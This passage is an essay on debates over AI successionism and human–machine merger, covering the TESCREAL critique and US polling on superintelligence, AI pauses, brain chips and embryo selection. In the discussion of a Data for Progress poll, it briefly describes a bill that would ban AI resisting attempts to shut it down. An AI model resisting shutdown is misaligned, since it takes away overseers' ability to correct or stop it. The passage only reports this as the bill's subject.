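Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander both support a global pause, but disagree about what individuals should do without one. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. Alexander fears that if only the most safety-minded people and companies stop, the race will continue among those who care less about safety. Vinge made a similar argument in 1993 about banning automation.

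### One movement or several

Some critics see the debate over whether to merge with AI or make way for it as a dispute within a single movement. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (whose adherents look forward to spreading through space), the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these ideologies share members, funders and a hope that advanced AI will bring utopia, and that they descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

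In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to recent journalism that presents successionists as a separate group of extremists. In Torres's view, successionists want machines to displace humans, while people like Altman want to become machines themselves, and either way *Homo sapiens* disappears. Torres also calls it implausible that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans, as some transhumanists say, because posthumans would have no use for humans and would want the resources humans use up.

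This is a serious objection to Vinge's and Kurzweil's picture of unenhanced people with devoted servants. Posthumans might care for ordinary humans out of affection or respect, as people care for elderly parents, but that concern would have to survive competition from posthumans who didn't share it. Mohseni found the same problem with AI.

Calling both futures "extinction" obscures an important difference in whether people die, though. A successor could end the biological species by killing everyone. The species would also end if everyone uploaded voluntarily, but whether anyone had died would depend on disputed theories of personal identity.

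Supporters of enhancement also reply that eugenicists used the law to sterilise people against their will, whereas transhumanists want individuals to decide for themselves. One of the World Transhumanist Association's aims was access for everyone. An idea's origins don't settle whether it is good, and a memory implant would help a patient just as much whatever Huxley believed. But the comparison with eugenics has some force for embryo selection, where parents rank possible children by predicted IQ. Parents may also feel less free to decline once most others are doing it, because their child could fall behind.

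Grouping these ideologies together helps trace where ideas came from, but it is less useful for predicting what people want. The group includes Altman, who is building superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to forbid it. Torres can answer that Yudkowsky still hopes for a digital future eventually, but his disagreement with Altman over whether to build superintelligence now is more important to people alive today.

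### Self-determination and who benefits

Teslo complains that even the hopeful plans leave people very little to decide. Under the strongest form of handover, she expects humans to live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct. She asks what democracy would mean there, how people would remain useful to one another, and when most of humanity agreed to it. She also doubts anyone could establish that a godlike AI was benevolent enough to be given control.

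Her objection is strongest against "God" and weaker against "Parliament of Angels", in which people can vote for themselves. It also applies to some mergers, because a person whose biological part contributes a thousandth of their thinking might have no more influence over the whole than a citizen has under a benevolent AI, and could not leave.

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of praising democracy while imposing dangerous technology on people who never agreed to it. A superintelligence might affect everyone at once and be impossible to withdraw. Nobody voted on the internet or the car either, but individuals could choose not to drive, and governments could regulate cars after seeing the harm.

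Truthdig's article on Altman predicts, as The Nation does, that the rich will keep the merger for themselves. Prices often fall, and almost everyone in rich countries now has a phone more powerful than any early supercomputer. But brain surgery and IVF depend on skilled staff, so they may not get cheaper as quickly.

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 54% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. There is also support for sharing the gains. Verasight (2026) asked 1,690 adults in June whether AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund, and 69% agreed. Support fell to 64% when the question linked the idea to Senator Bernie Sanders.

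### Polls on superintelligence

In an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that humans stay in control. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, while 33% saw a high risk of extinction. These answers suggest the public is unlikely to welcome a handover of control to AI. But neither question asked people to choose between flawed human leaders and a trustworthy AI, which is the choice Alexander has in mind.

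Answers vary more on whether to slow or stop AI. The 2023 poll below is from Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*, and the 2025 figures are from Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The three September 2026 polls are from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

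| Pollster and date | US sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | 1,118 people | Should regulation aim to prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 30% never, 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
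| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development or continue it? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| YouGov for CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Stop AI, slow it down or carry on? | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

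Much of the variation comes from the wording. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Public First gave people one argument for a pause, that AI was already advanced enough, and one against, that more powerful models would greatly benefit humanity. Between 45% and 51% chose a pause in each of the six countries surveyed. The bill in the Data for Progress poll would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down. Few people want a machine that resists being shut down, so a question that mentions this should attract more support for a ban than one about superintelligence in general.

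Answers can also change when pollsters ask about China. In Fox's poll, people had to choose between caution and staying ahead, and most chose caution. CBS found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, but also want AI development to slow down. Some people probably hold both views and have not decided which should take priority. Among Trump voters in the Public First poll, slightly more wanted a pause than wanted to continue, but nearly half said the country must not fall behind even if staying ahead is risky.

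Survey answers also depend on whether people can say they are unsure. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares two earlier surveys. In one, about half thought AI was developing too fast and 19% were uncertain. In the other, 72% wanted to slow it down.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions and emphasises a poll finding that 64% of people oppose developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe. The figures in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* show that more than half of that 64% would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and controllable. The poll therefore shows majority support for requiring proof of safety first, but not for a permanent ban. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Torres's claim that approximately all 8.3 billion people on Earth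 reject a future run by superintelligence or posthumans goes well beyond this evidence.

Most Americans expect someone to build superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but companies cannot treat that expectation as consent.

### Polls on implants and embryos

None of those polls asked whether people would like to merge with AI, so the closest evidence comes from surveys about enhancement. In November 2021 the Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults about computer chips in the brain that would let people process information much faster and more accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, while 56% thought it would be bad, and 78% would not want one themselves. However, 77% favoured using brain chips to help paralysed people move.

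The same survey found that 59% would find the enhancing chip more acceptable if people could turn its effects on and off. This suggests that people resist the chip partly because they want control, which a permanent merger would not give them. Pew's respondents answered before ChatGPT existed, so they had little reason to think of implants as a way to keep up with AI. Describing implants that way might increase support, or it might reduce support by making people worry about AI as well as surgery.

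People are more open to embryo selection, though their answers again depend on its purpose. In a survey of 6,823 Americans published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked about a free, safe test that would slightly raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college. Among those asked to imagine they were already using IVF, 38% said they would probably use it. For comparison, 68% would probably pay for a course to prepare the child for the entrance exam. In a 2024 study by Rémy Furrer and colleagues, 77% of American adults approved of screening embryos for physical diseases, but only 36% approved of it for behavioural traits. Approval fell when people first saw a list of possible concerns.

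These surveys suggest that the public would support implants that treat disabilities and disease, which come first on Kurzweil's path, and reject implants that make healthy people more intelligent. Opinion could change, as it did with IVF, which alarmed many people before the first births. But each treatment would win approval as medicine, so a society could come close to merging with machines before anyone asked the public whether it wanted to.
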